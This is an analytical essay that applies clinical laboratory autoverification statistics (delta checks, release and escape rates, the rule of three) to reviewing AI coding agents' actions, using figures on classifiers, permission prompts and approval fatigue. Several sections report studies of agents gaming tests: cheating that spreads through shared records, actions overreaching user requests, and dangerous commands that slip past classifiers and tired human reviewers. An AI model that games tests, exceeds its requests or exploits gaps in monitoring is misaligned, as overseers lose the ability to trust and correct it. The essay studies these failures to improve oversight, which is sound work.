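How much an alarm means depends on how common the error is. Suppose that one sample in 2,000 is a swap, that the delta check catches half of all swaps, and that it also stops 5% of correctly labelled samples. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is a real swap:

P(swap | alarm) = (0.5 × 0.0005) / (0.5 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.9995) ≈ 0.005

So about 0.5% of the alarms are real. The same calculation is easier to follow with 200,000 samples.

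| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 swapped samples | 50 | 50 |
| 199,900 correctly labelled samples | 9,995 | 189,905 |

Staff would investigate 10,045 alarms to find 50 swaps, or about 200 alarms per swap. Another 50 swaps would pass the check, so about one in 3,800 passing samples would still be a swap. The check therefore roughly halves the risk that a released result comes from a swapped sample.

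These inputs are illustrative, and the swap rate is the least certain of them. *Identification errors in pathology and laboratory medicine* (2004) puts identification errors at 0.05% of transfusion specimens (one in 2,000) but around 1% of general laboratory specimens. A more direct method is to compare the blood types of samples that carry the same patient's name. *How many mislabelled samples go unidentified?* reports 3.17 discrepancies per 1,000 from such a comparison, and an estimate of 4.32 per 1,000 when the laboratory's recognised mislabellings are added. Even with that rate, a nearly ninefold increase in swaps, the formula gives about 23 false alarms for every real one, so only about 4% of alarms are real.

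Laboratories' own records give a rate close to the lower figure. Schifman, Talbert and Souers (2017), in *Delta check practices and outcomes*, collected 4,505 testing episodes with delta alarms from 49 laboratories. Staff traced 12 of them, or 0.3%, to a mislabelled sample. Other faults were more common, including 77 cases of interference, 62 of contamination and 51 of clotting. About 5% of the episodes involved a testing problem of any kind. Lecture slides from ARUP, a laboratory in Salt Lake City, give earlier estimates of 0.4% to 6% for true specimen errors.

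Some problems probably went unnoticed, since laboratories didn't investigate every alarm. When they suspected a problem and drew a fresh sample, the alarm persisted in 69.4% of cases, according to Ford (2015), so many of the suspicious changes were real. These alarms are false as signs of laboratory error, but they can still be medically useful. A sudden rise in creatinine, for example, can reveal acute kidney injury, which *Delta Checks in the clinical laboratory* lists among the more promising uses of the check.

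### Choosing tests, and patients with no history

A test can reveal a swap only if its results are steady within one person but differ between people. The index of individuality is the variation within a person divided by the variation between people. A test with an index below about 0.6 is a good candidate for delta checks. Rimac and colleagues recommend them only for tests that have a low index and that doctors order often.

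Simulated swaps show why both kinds of variation matter. Ovens and Naugler (*How useful are delta checks in the 21st century?*, 2012) took about 8,000 pairs of inpatient results for each of five tests in Calgary and randomly swapped 1% of the second results. Sodium stays within a narrow range in almost everyone, so a check with a 5% limit caught only 11% of the swaps. Creatinine varies more between people because it depends on muscle mass and kidney function. The most sensitive creatinine check caught 83% of the swaps, but it also stopped half of the correct results.

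Ovens and Naugler describe a "best" delta check that combines the highest sensitivity and the highest specificity from their results, although the two figures belong to different checks. They estimate that 12% of its alarms would be real if one sample in 1,000 were swapped. For the actual creatinine check at the same swap rate, about 0.17% of alarms, or one in 600, would be real.

A better candidate is mean corpuscular volume (MCV), the average size of a person's red cells, which changes little from day to day. Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues trained models to detect swapped samples using blood counts from a German hospital, and found MCV the most useful single value (*Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, 2025). They assumed that 0.5% of samples were swaps and set the models to catch 80% of them. Using all nine values in the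 blood count instead of MCV alone raised the share of alarms that were real from about 5% to about 17%, which still left about five in six false. The simulation excluded patients who had recently had a transfusion.

Delta checks can't protect a patient who has no previous result. At Bellvitge, where the study included only inpatients, 46% to 63% of results had an earlier one to compare with, depending on the test. Accepting older results covers more patients but allows more time for the patient's true value to change. Lenicek Krleza and colleagues recommend an interval of two to five days. The laboratory in Ankara went back a year and still found a previous creatinine for only 73% of results.

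The previous result can also be the faulty one. Ford reports that in the survey by Schifman and colleagues, 23.8% of the testing problems lay in the earlier sample, yet staff checked the current sample 36 times as often as the earlier one. Schifman suspected that fetching an old tube was too much trouble.

### When many patients change at once

One failed delta check usually reflects a change in the patient. If several unrelated patients in a row seem to have got worse, the analyser is the more likely cause. In *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues (2026) built an alarm on this idea at Gazi University in Ankara, using the 19% limit for creatinine.

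A result scores +1 if it has risen by more than the limit, −1 if it has fallen by more than the limit, and 0 otherwise. The program adds up the scores of the last 20 patients who had a previous result, dropping the oldest score when a new one arrives, and expresses the sum as a percentage of 20. It raises an alarm if the percentage rises above +35% or falls below −30% three times in a row, meaning about seven more rises than falls, or six more falls than rises. A fault in the analyser shows up in this sum because it shifts all patients' results in the same direction, while ordinary changes partly cancel out.

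To test the method, Yilmaz and colleagues divided a week of real results into 55 batches and raised or lowered every value by 15%. This error is below the individual limit, so a creatinine result would still pass if the patient's true level had not changed. If the true level had risen by 5%, the result would show a rise of almost 21% and fail. The method missed the error in 4 of the 55 batches with raised values and in none with lowered values, an overall sensitivity of 96%. The median delay before detection was 18 minutes, by which time the error had affected 34 patients when it raised results and 29 when it lowered them.

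It also raised false alarms in 8 of the 55 unaltered batches, a specificity of 86%. That is roughly one a day, and three specialists receive each alarm on their phones. Filtering the results by analyser and looking for a pattern takes about five minutes, so this rate seems tolerable. But the performance may not carry over to other settings, because the limits came from the same week of results used to test them. The simulation also applied the error to all four analysers at once. If only one analyser drifted, accurate results from the other three would make the error harder to detect.

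### What to compare an agent's work with

The nearest thing to a patient's previous result is the state of the system before the agent acted. Software can record the files, database entries and access rights beforehand and compare them with what is there afterwards. The difficulty is that people use agents to change things, whereas a patient's results are supposed to stay much the same.

A before-and-after check therefore works best on things the task gives no reason to change. If the owner of the invoice program asks for a repair, the calculation should change, but the number of customers, the record of past payments and the list of people with access should not. Even a small change in any of these is a reason to hold the work. The index of individuality suggests choosing quantities that stay steady when the agent does the job properly and move when it doesn't. The number of customer records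 qualifies, but the number of edited lines doesn't, because a sound repair might take three lines or three hundred.

A laboratory can hold a result after measuring it, but an agent's action has to run before the state it produces can be compared with the earlier one. An operator who wants to use the comparison to decide what to release must therefore let the agent work on a copy, or hold the finished change before it reaches the live system. The comparison also covers only what the software recorded, so it would miss a customer list copied to an outside server.

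Repeated tasks produce a record more like a patient's medical history. Suppose an agent prepares a company's invoices every month. The operator could run it several times on the same month's data to measure how much its output varies between runs, which corresponds to CVa. Real month-to-month variation in the business corresponds to CVi. If these were 3% and 6%, the 99% limit would be √2 × 2.58 × √(3² + 6²), or about 24.5%. After a month with 1,200 invoices, the system would hold the next month's batch if it had fewer than 906 or more than 1,494.

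That would catch an agent that billed everyone twice or loaded only one region's customers. It would miss a slightly wrong tax rate, which would leave the number of invoices unchanged and barely alter their total value. It would also miss gradual drift, because a figure that grows by 5% a month never exceeds the limit but is 80% higher after a year. As with the diluted blood samples, an error that gets through becomes the baseline for the next comparison. Comparing each new run with a reference run that someone has checked, as well as with the previous run, would reduce the problems of drift and faulty baselines.

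The equivalent of the Ankara method for AI agents is to track the share of actions held for review across many runs. If an operator's rules normally hold 4% of actions and the figure jumps to 12% on the day of a model update, the update is a more likely cause than a chance run of unusual requests. A sudden fall is also worth investigating, because a broken check that passes everything produces fewer holds. The rate will also change for harmless reasons, such as a new team with different work, much as Yilmaz and colleagues saw false alarms when the mix of patients shifted. A change in the rate doesn't identify the faulty action, and it appears only after a number of faulty actions have gone ahead. This delay can do more harm than it would in a laboratory, which can telephone 34 doctors with corrected creatinine results, because an operator may have no way to recall 34 payments.

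The analogy is weakest for new tasks. A patient's second blood test can usually be compared with the first, and physiology limits how far most results can move in a few days. An agent may get a different job every time, and a CVi can't be estimated for work that nobody has requested before. A legitimate request can also change everything at once, as when a company moves all its customer records to a new database. Unlike a blood sample, an agent may also be able to read last month's figures and produce similar ones.

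An operator must therefore decide what the software does when there is no previous result. If it skips the delta check, unfamiliar work gets less scrutiny than routine work. The Shanghai rules are stricter with new cases, because a report may skip the ordinary limit check only if it has a previous result. Similarly, an agent's first attempt at a task could face tighter limits on size and target than later attempts.

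## Release rate and error escape: what each number measures

Tighter limits send more work to reviewers. Laboratories usually report this effect as a release rate, the share of outputs released without human review. One system can have several release rates, depending on what counts as an output.

At Çinpolat's hospital in Turkey, the rules released 71.1% of test results but only 21% of tubes. The laboratory runs general chemistry and immunoassays (antibody-based tests for substances such as hormones and tumour markers) from the same tube and reports them together, so one unusual value sends the whole report to a specialist. If 71.1% of tests pass and results are independent, 26% of four-test tubes will pass and 18% of five-test tubes. Çinpolat also cites a calculation that a healthy person with 20 results has a 64% chance of at least one falling outside its reference range (1 − 0.95²⁰),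 because each range covers 95% of healthy people.

A clinician waiting for one potassium result benefits from the 71%. The specialists' workload depends more on the 21%, because they still have to attend to about four tubes in five.

The gap was smaller in Shenyang, where each sample has the same four clotting tests. After the system went live, about 93% of single tests and 78.86% of whole samples passed. If the four tests passed or failed independently, about 75% of samples would pass, so held tests fell in the same samples slightly more often than chance would predict. Wang and colleagues compared their whole-sample rate with a US laboratory's 99.5%, which is a single-test rate. Comparing single-test rates for both laboratories removes more than two thirds of the difference.

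### Actions and runs

An agent's run, meaning all the actions it takes on one task, corresponds to the tube. If the rules release 99% of actions and the holds are independent, a run of 100 actions has a 37% chance of finishing without a hold (0.99¹⁰⁰), and the forty-call invoice repair has a 67% chance. For nine in ten 100-action runs to finish without a hold, the rules would have to release about 99.9% of actions.

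Real holds are unlikely to be independent. An agent that meets a hold may try a similar action and meet another, which concentrates the holds in fewer runs. More than 37% of runs would then finish without a hold, at the same 99% release rate per action.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. If 1% of actions were blocked at random, any three consecutive actions would all be blocked one time in a million, so three blocks in a row almost always mean that the agent is stuck or keeps trying something that was blocked. Twenty blocks in total are much weaker evidence of a problem, because at the same 1% rate a session would reach twenty after about 2,000 actions even if the agent did nothing wrong.

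A hold doesn't always interrupt anyone. Anthropic says that Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user directly. The number of interruptions, which may be far lower than the number of holds, is therefore a better measure of how much human time the system takes.

Harmless actions can also inflate the release rate. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, of which 80 only read files and 20 change state. If the rules release all the reads and hold one of the state-changing actions, the release rate is 99% for all actions and 95% for the ones that can do damage. If the agent read twice as many files, the first figure would rise and the second would stay the same.

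### From 40% to 99.5%

The US laboratory in Wang's comparison is the core chemistry laboratory of the University of Iowa's hospitals. Krasowski and colleagues report in *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* that the laboratory raised its release rate from 40% to 99.5% of tests over 13 years.

The laboratory did this with more specific rules. Besides the usual checks, they cover the dilution of very concentrated samples and "absurd" values that a living patient is unlikely to have. A rule that looks for a particular fault reduces the need to hold every unusual result. *An Objective Approach to Deriving the Clinical Performance of Autoverification Limits* (Loh, Tan and colleagues, 2022) cites Iowa as an example of limits set at physiological extremes instead of at the edge of the healthy range. A potassium level above 8 mmol/L, for instance,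 is generally incompatible with life.

Iowa also releases a high percentage of critical values automatically, whereas the Croatian recommendations and the Shenyang rules require a person to review all of them. Part of the difference in release rates therefore comes from a decision about the purpose of holding results, and that part doesn't show which laboratory makes fewer mistakes.

The release rate also depends on the mix of tests. Iowa's rates were highest for its most common tests, such as albumin (99.8%) and the eight tests of the basic metabolic panel (99.6%). They were lowest for some drug levels, including lithium and methotrexate, mostly because staff had to dilute those samples and enter the results by hand. Çinpolat's laboratory released 73.3% of routine results but 65% of emergency ones. It released 47.9% of glucose results, because staff often didn't know whether the patient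 had fasted.

Rimac and colleagues recommend that a laboratory decide, before it verifies its rules, what percentage of results they should release. This target helps with planning staff time, but a laboratory can always reach it by widening its limits, so it also needs to measure the errors that the wider limits let through.

### Calculating escapes

The number of escapes depends on how many outputs there are (*N*), what share of them are wrong or harmful (*p*, the prevalence), and what share of those the system holds (*s*, the sensitivity). False holds depend on the specificity (*c*), the share of sound outputs that the system releases.

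escapes = *N* × *p* × (1 − *s*)

false holds = *N* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*)

error rate among released outputs = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*]

Suppose 10 of 10,000 agent actions (0.1%) are wrong or harmful, and a check has a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 99.6%. These rates match Anthropic's measurements of its own classifier, as reported by the website gu-log (2026). On average, the check would hold 8.3 of the 10 bad actions and let 1.7 escape. It would also hold about 40 of the 9,990 sound actions, so reviewers would see about 48 holds, of which about one in six would be justified. About one in 5,900 released actions would be bad, compared with one in 1,000 without the check.

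The release rate in this example is 99.5%. If the check stopped catching bad actions but still made the same 40 false holds, escapes would rise from 1.7 to 10, while the release rate would go up by less than a tenth of a percentage point. When errors are rare, the release rate depends almost entirely on how often the system releases sound outputs.

The same formulas fit the Shenyang trial of May 2017, in which two people read every sample.

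| | Shenyang, May 2017 | Agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 13,949 samples | 10,000 actions |
| Prevalence of errors | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sensitivity | 99.4% | 83% |
| Specificity | 82.7% | 99.6% |
| Release rate | 77.6% | 99.5% |
| False holds | 2,263 | 40 |
| Share of holds that were justified | 27% | 17% |
| Escapes | 5 | 1.7 |
| Errors among released outputs | 1 in 2,166 | 1 in about 5,900 |

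Shenyang's rules missed a much smaller share of the errors, but their releases contained more errors because problems were about 60 times as common. Developers should expect the same effect when they move a check from routine work to harder work. If 1% of the 10,000 actions were bad instead of 0.1%, the same check would release 17 bad actions.

Sensitivity also averages over different kinds of error. All five of Shenyang's escapes were tiny clots, so the rules were weak against that fault even though overall sensitivity was 99.4%. The formulas do not weight errors by harm, so a deleted test file and a deleted customer database each count as one escape.

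The held outputs alone don't show how many errors escaped. Suppose reviewers confirm 8 real errors among them. The check may have caught 80% of 10 errors and missed 2, or caught 10% of 80 errors and missed 72. To tell these cases apart, someone has to test the check with known errors or look at what it released.

### Ways to estimate what escaped

The cheapest method is to simulate errors on a computer. Loh and colleagues took about 5,000 past results from community patients in Singapore for each of 12 tests and assumed that all of them were correct. They set limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles, which fixes specificity at 90%. They then raised every result by the largest error that an Australasian quality scheme allows for that test. The share that then exceeded the upper limit is the sensitivity to an error of that size.

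For chloride, which varies little between people, a 3% error put 50% of results over the limit. For GGT, a liver enzyme that varies widely, a 12% error put only 6.1% of results over the limit, compared with 5% of the original results. The limit therefore holds incorrect GGT results for review only slightly more often than correct ones.

Loh and colleagues double these figures to allow for errors in the other direction, which the lower limit can catch. Doubling gives chloride a sensitivity of 100%, which can't be right, because a chloride of 103 mmol/L measured 3% too high comes out at about 106, and the limits of 100 to 107 would miss it. A result can't be both too high and too low, so if errors go either way equally often, the average sensitivity stays near the one-sided figure. Loh and colleagues suggest that limits need a sensitivity of about 80% to 95%, but by the one-sided figures, none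 of the 12 tests exceeds 50%.

These results apply to limit checks on their own, and to one size of error. Other layers may catch what the limits miss, and a swapped tube can change a result by far more than 12%. The method also can't detect errors already in the historical data.

Laboratories also use simulated cases to check that the software follows its rules. Gao and colleagues wrote 503 simulated thyroid reports, and their system held all 307 it was supposed to hold. They wrote cases for each category of rule, so a fault nobody had thought of would be missing from both the rules and the test.

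A seeded error is a known error that someone plants in the real process. When Çinpolat had no suitable patient samples, the laboratory made some by adding interfering substances to the blood. An agent's operator could plant a refund to the wrong account in a copy of the payment system. The share of seeded errors caught is an estimate of *s*, which the operator can use to estimate how many natural errors escaped. If a check catches 80% of the seeded errors and 8 natural errors, there were probably about 10 natural errors, of which about 2 escaped.

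This works only if natural errors are as easy to catch as the seeds. If the check catches only half of the natural errors, there were 16 of them and 8 escaped. Seeds can easily be too obvious, because people plant the mistakes they already have in mind. gu-log reports that the classifier in the example above missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out but 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overreaching, although the two sets contain different kinds of misbehaviour.

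Comparing the rules with human reviewers uses real errors instead of invented ones. It treats whatever the reviewers would have stopped as an error, so it misses errors that both the rules and the reviewers overlook, and when a reviewer is wrong, the disagreement counts against the rules. The estimate also depends on who reviews the outputs, as the results of Ünlü Gül and colleagues show. The comparison also requires people to read the outputs that the system was meant to spare them. Çinpolat's laboratory had a release rate of 71.1% but no escape rate to go with it. It didn't compare the rules' decision with a reviewer's for every sample, and Çinpolat acknowledges that it therefore couldn't calculate its rates of false acceptance and false rejection.

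Complaints are easy to collect, but an escaped error leads to a complaint only if someone notices it, traces it to the laboratory and reports it. Shenyang's rules released about 66,000 samples in their first six months. Suppose that one in 5,000 was wrong and that clinicians reported 5% of the wrong ones. There would have been about 13 escapes and, on average, 0.66 complaints, and the chance of no complaints would have been about 52% (e^−0.66).

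### What a clean sample can establish

Reviewers often reread some of the released outputs and find no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation gives an upper bound on it.

Suppose that a share *r* of released outputs is wrong and that someone checks *n* of them, chosen at random. If the errors are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which this chance falls to 5%:

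(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0. For small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the sample contains one error instead of none, the bound is about 4.7/*n*.

During the trial of the thyroid system in Beijing, 4,540 specimens passed the rules. Two senior technologists reread 151 of them and found no escapes. The upper bound on the escape rate is therefore 3/151, or about 2%, which is compatible with up to 90 escapes among the 4,540. Shenyang's readers found no escapes among 11,257 releases in June 2017, which gives an upper bound of about one in 3,750. At that rate, up to 18 errors could have escaped in the next six months.

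Establishing a low error rate requires checking many actions. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one released action in 10,000 is bad, a reviewer would have to read 30,000 actions and find no bad ones, which would take 250 hours at 30 seconds each.

Measuring escapes with seeded errors takes far fewer checks than rereading outputs, because every seed tests whether the check catches an error. If a check catches all of 300 seeds, its miss rate is probably below 1%. If 0.1% of actions contain errors, the escape rate is then probably below one in 100,000 actions. Establishing that directly would take 300,000 rereadings that found no errors. The smaller sample is enough only if the prevalence of errors is known and the seeds resemble real errors.

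The rule of three also allows only for chance in sampling and assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. The Beijing trial illustrates the problem, with false holds rather than escapes. Technologists reviewed about 137 specimens, a random tenth of the 1,373 that the rules held, and found no false holds. The rule of three would give an upper bound of about 2% on the false-hold rate. Later, in routine use, a review of 381 held specimens found 36, or 9.4%, that the rules had stopped only because a limit was too tight. If the true rate had been 9.4% all along, the chance of a random sample of 137 containing none would have been about 1 in 700,000. More likely, the reviewers applied a different standard the second time, or the specimens had changed.

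### When errors come in groups

Outputs that share a cause can all be right or all be wrong, so checking a hundred of them tells a reviewer little more than checking one. Çinpolat's laboratory saw a mild case of this during its trial. Unstable voltage or changes in water conductivity slightly altered some results for electrolytes (a group that includes sodium and potassium). Each result stayed within its limits and passed its delta check, so they kept meeting the rules for approval until reviewers noticed the problem. The laboratory then narrowed the limits for those tests.

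Statisticians allow for grouping by reducing the sample size. If a sample consists of groups of *m* outputs, and ρ measures how alike the outputs in a group are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), the effective sample size is roughly

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 runs of 100 actions each and finds no errors. If the 10,000 actions were independent, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.03%. If the correlation between errors in the same run (ρ) is only 0.1, the effective sample is about 920 actions and the bound rises to 0.33%, about eleven times as high.

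Unlike blood samples, agents can also pass errors to one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this, most with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Their instructions forbade them to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the fault. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke the rules to make the faulty test pass.

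In teams of seven that shared an empty record of earlier work, none of the 155 agents cheated. The rule of three would put the cheating rate below 2%. In a related experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In smaller teams whose shared record labelled a teammate's cheat "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated.

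The 155 clean results were accurate for agents that had seen no one cheat. They could not be used to predict what the same model would do after seeing a cheat, because the rule of three applies only when future outputs come from the same conditions as the sample.

The task made just as much difference. Each network experiment used one of two problems. Cheating reached 30% of agents by the last round on one problem, while all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the other. A reviewer who had sampled only the second problem could have claimed an upper bound of 0.1% on the cheating rate, based on a sample far larger than most laboratories use.

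Cheating spread even when the reviewer caught it. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a sensitivity of 99.4%. Another agent then saw each cheat in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected, and in 59 of the 172 cases (34%) that agent cheated too. The escape formula treats the prevalence of cheating, *p*, as fixed, but here a held output could raise *p* among the agents that read it. If *p* rose from 2% to 34%, the same reviewer would let about 20 cheats escape per 10,000 outputs instead of about one.

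These rates come from tasks that an honest agent could not pass, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Ordinary work offers fewer reasons to cheat, and models differ. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, which puts an upper bound of about 3.6% on its rate of failing to report in this kind of task.

Still, the experiments suggest how to group an agent's actions when sampling them. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% and 32%). Actions within one conversation, or by agents that share a record, therefore belong to the same group. A reviewer with time to read 300 actions will learn more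 from one action in each of 300 unconnected runs than from 100 actions in each of three runs, if one action is enough to reveal the error.

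## What human reviewers catch

How good a release criterion needs to be depends on how much the human reviewers it replaces would catch. A classifier that misses one dangerous command in nine is a good substitute for reviewers who miss most of them, but not for reviewers who miss one in a hundred.

### One dangerous prompt for each of 1,053 testers

In 2026 Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

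Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved, and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a reviewer like these testers read everything that the classifier released, the share of commands stopped would rise from 89.0% to 89.6% (943 commands). The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, so they tended to miss the same commands.

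If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer would have to read about 175,000 released actions to stop one additional harmful action. At five seconds each, that would take about 240 hours.

Sending the commands that the classifier holds to such a reviewer could be worse than having no reviewer. If the testers could have approved held commands and had decided as they did in the experiment, only the 137 commands (13.0%) that both they and the classifier rejected would have been stopped. The real loss would probably be smaller, because people may take more care with a command once they know that a classifier has held it.

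There is some evidence that people approve many overreaching actions even when a screen refers all of them for review. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling. For 44 of the participants, a model screened the actions first and referred ten to them, including all seven that overreached. These participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions and stopped the other 54%. Some of the approvals were probably deliberate, since a traveller may be glad that the assistant rang the airport.

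Anthropic's testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the clearly dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The later rate is only slightly higher than the 3% of all permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse. Tiredness is the obvious explanation, though if faster clickers reached more prompts, some of the fall reflects who was still being tested late in a session. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when the command appeared.

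### How far the result carries

Anthropic was evaluating its own product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. It hasn't listed the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The experiment also measured only sensitivity, so a reviewer who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. Anthropic gives no false-hold figures from the experiment for either the testers or the classifier. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison accepted that constantly asking for confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through.

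The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing at risk and less reason to read carefully, although knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful. Real stakes don't reliably make people careful either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. For six of the seven types of action surveyed, the 65 who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did.

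Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers. The 34 who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. But they saw only 18 prompts, each in plain language, and more than a third of the actions overreached. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The 13.6% figure therefore describes a long run of mostly harmless technical prompts and should not be applied to every kind of human review.

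Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a seeded error that the supplied checks didn't detect. Participants were told in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, yet they found and fixed the error in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). The rate was 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, though only seven people were in the advanced group. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

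Participants also had little idea when they had failed. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed. Operators will therefore learn little about a review's accuracy by asking reviewers how confident they are.

### Approvals in ordinary use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety pipeline had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, on a scale of 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a live company database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every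 severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the two modes would have the same rate of serious harm per session. Users also chose their own mode, so the users and tasks may have differed between modes. The same mode was safer in this comparison and in the experiment, but the comparison is weak evidence of how much safer it is.

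Claude Code users reject 3% of prompts and 39% of plans, a contrast that is even harder to interpret. Neither figure is a catch rate, because nobody knows how many of the prompts and plans deserved rejection. A user may reject a sound plan after changing their mind about what to build. The rejection rate for plans also varies between systems. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a coding system called HULA, whose users approved 82% of its plans.

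Reviewers don't always read plans carefully. Of the ten software practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed, six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or just approved them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the result or could reverse it. This can be a sensible way to divide attention if the later inspection takes place. One of the ten worked out that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

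### Approval fatigue

People who tire of permission prompts may stop reading them or turn them off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They warn toolmakers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. If a tired user clicks "don't ask again", that one click can permanently exempt later commands from review.

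Closer attention would solve only part of the problem, because many approval prompts don't contain enough information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counts user review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a bare command on a single line. Plans and diffs (which show the lines a change adds and removes) give reviewers much more information.

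Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily take the same care with its commands. In Wu's survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that chance could easily explain. Such approvals were more common among developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands. The survey relied on self-reports, so the true rates may be higher.

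### Laboratory reviewers

Laboratory staff also read long queues in which most items are fine. Ünlü Gül and colleagues name fatigue as a risk of manual verification, though they didn't measure it. Of the 255 reports that their rules released, one of the seven reviewers would have stopped 6, and another reviewer would have stopped 45.

Miler, Nikolac Gabaj and Šimić found far less disagreement in *Verification of automated review, release and reporting of results*. Seven specialists would have stopped only 45 of the 198,879 results that the rules released, and would have released 2,057 (4.3%) of the 47,700 that the rules held. The Hatay reviewers would have released 32% to 66% of the reports that their rules held. The two studies used different units, since one report contains several results. Two of Miler's specialists had helped define the rules, which makes their agreement with the rules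 less surprising.

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so the most useful studies plant errors. Oosterhuis et al. (2000), in *Evaluation of LabRespond, a new automated validation system*, altered 163 of 5,421 test results and gave the whole set to nine clinical chemists and two programs. The best chemist caught 71.2% of the altered results and the worst caught 23.9%. The expert system VALAB caught 71.8%, and the newer LabRespond caught 77.9%. Replacing the worst chemist with VALAB would have tripled the catch rate on this test, and even replacing the best would not have lowered it.

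The programs also stopped many unaltered results. Oosterhuis et al. give false-positive rates of 82.7% for LabRespond and 83.6% for VALAB. These must be shares of the results stopped, since a program that rejected four fifths of all sound results would not be useful. The chemists' rates ranged from 27.8% to 86.7%, so at least one chemist had a far lower rate than either program. Some of these false positives may have been justified, since at least 118 of the 281 results rejected by three or more chemists were not planted errors.

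Researchers have also compared human reviewers with models at detecting swapped samples. *Identifying mislabelled samples* (2021) describes a simulation based on pairs of current and previous results for electrolytes, urea and creatinine. Laboratory staff correctly classified 77.8% of the pairs they reviewed, compared with 86.5% for the simplest of eight machine-learning models and 92.1% for the best. AHRQ PSNet's *Machine learning models outperform manual result review*, a summary from a US health agency, reports that models also did better than people on blood counts. Individual skill also matters. In an earlier experiment described in *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control*, a statistical model beat seven of eleven laboratory experts and was no worse than the other four.

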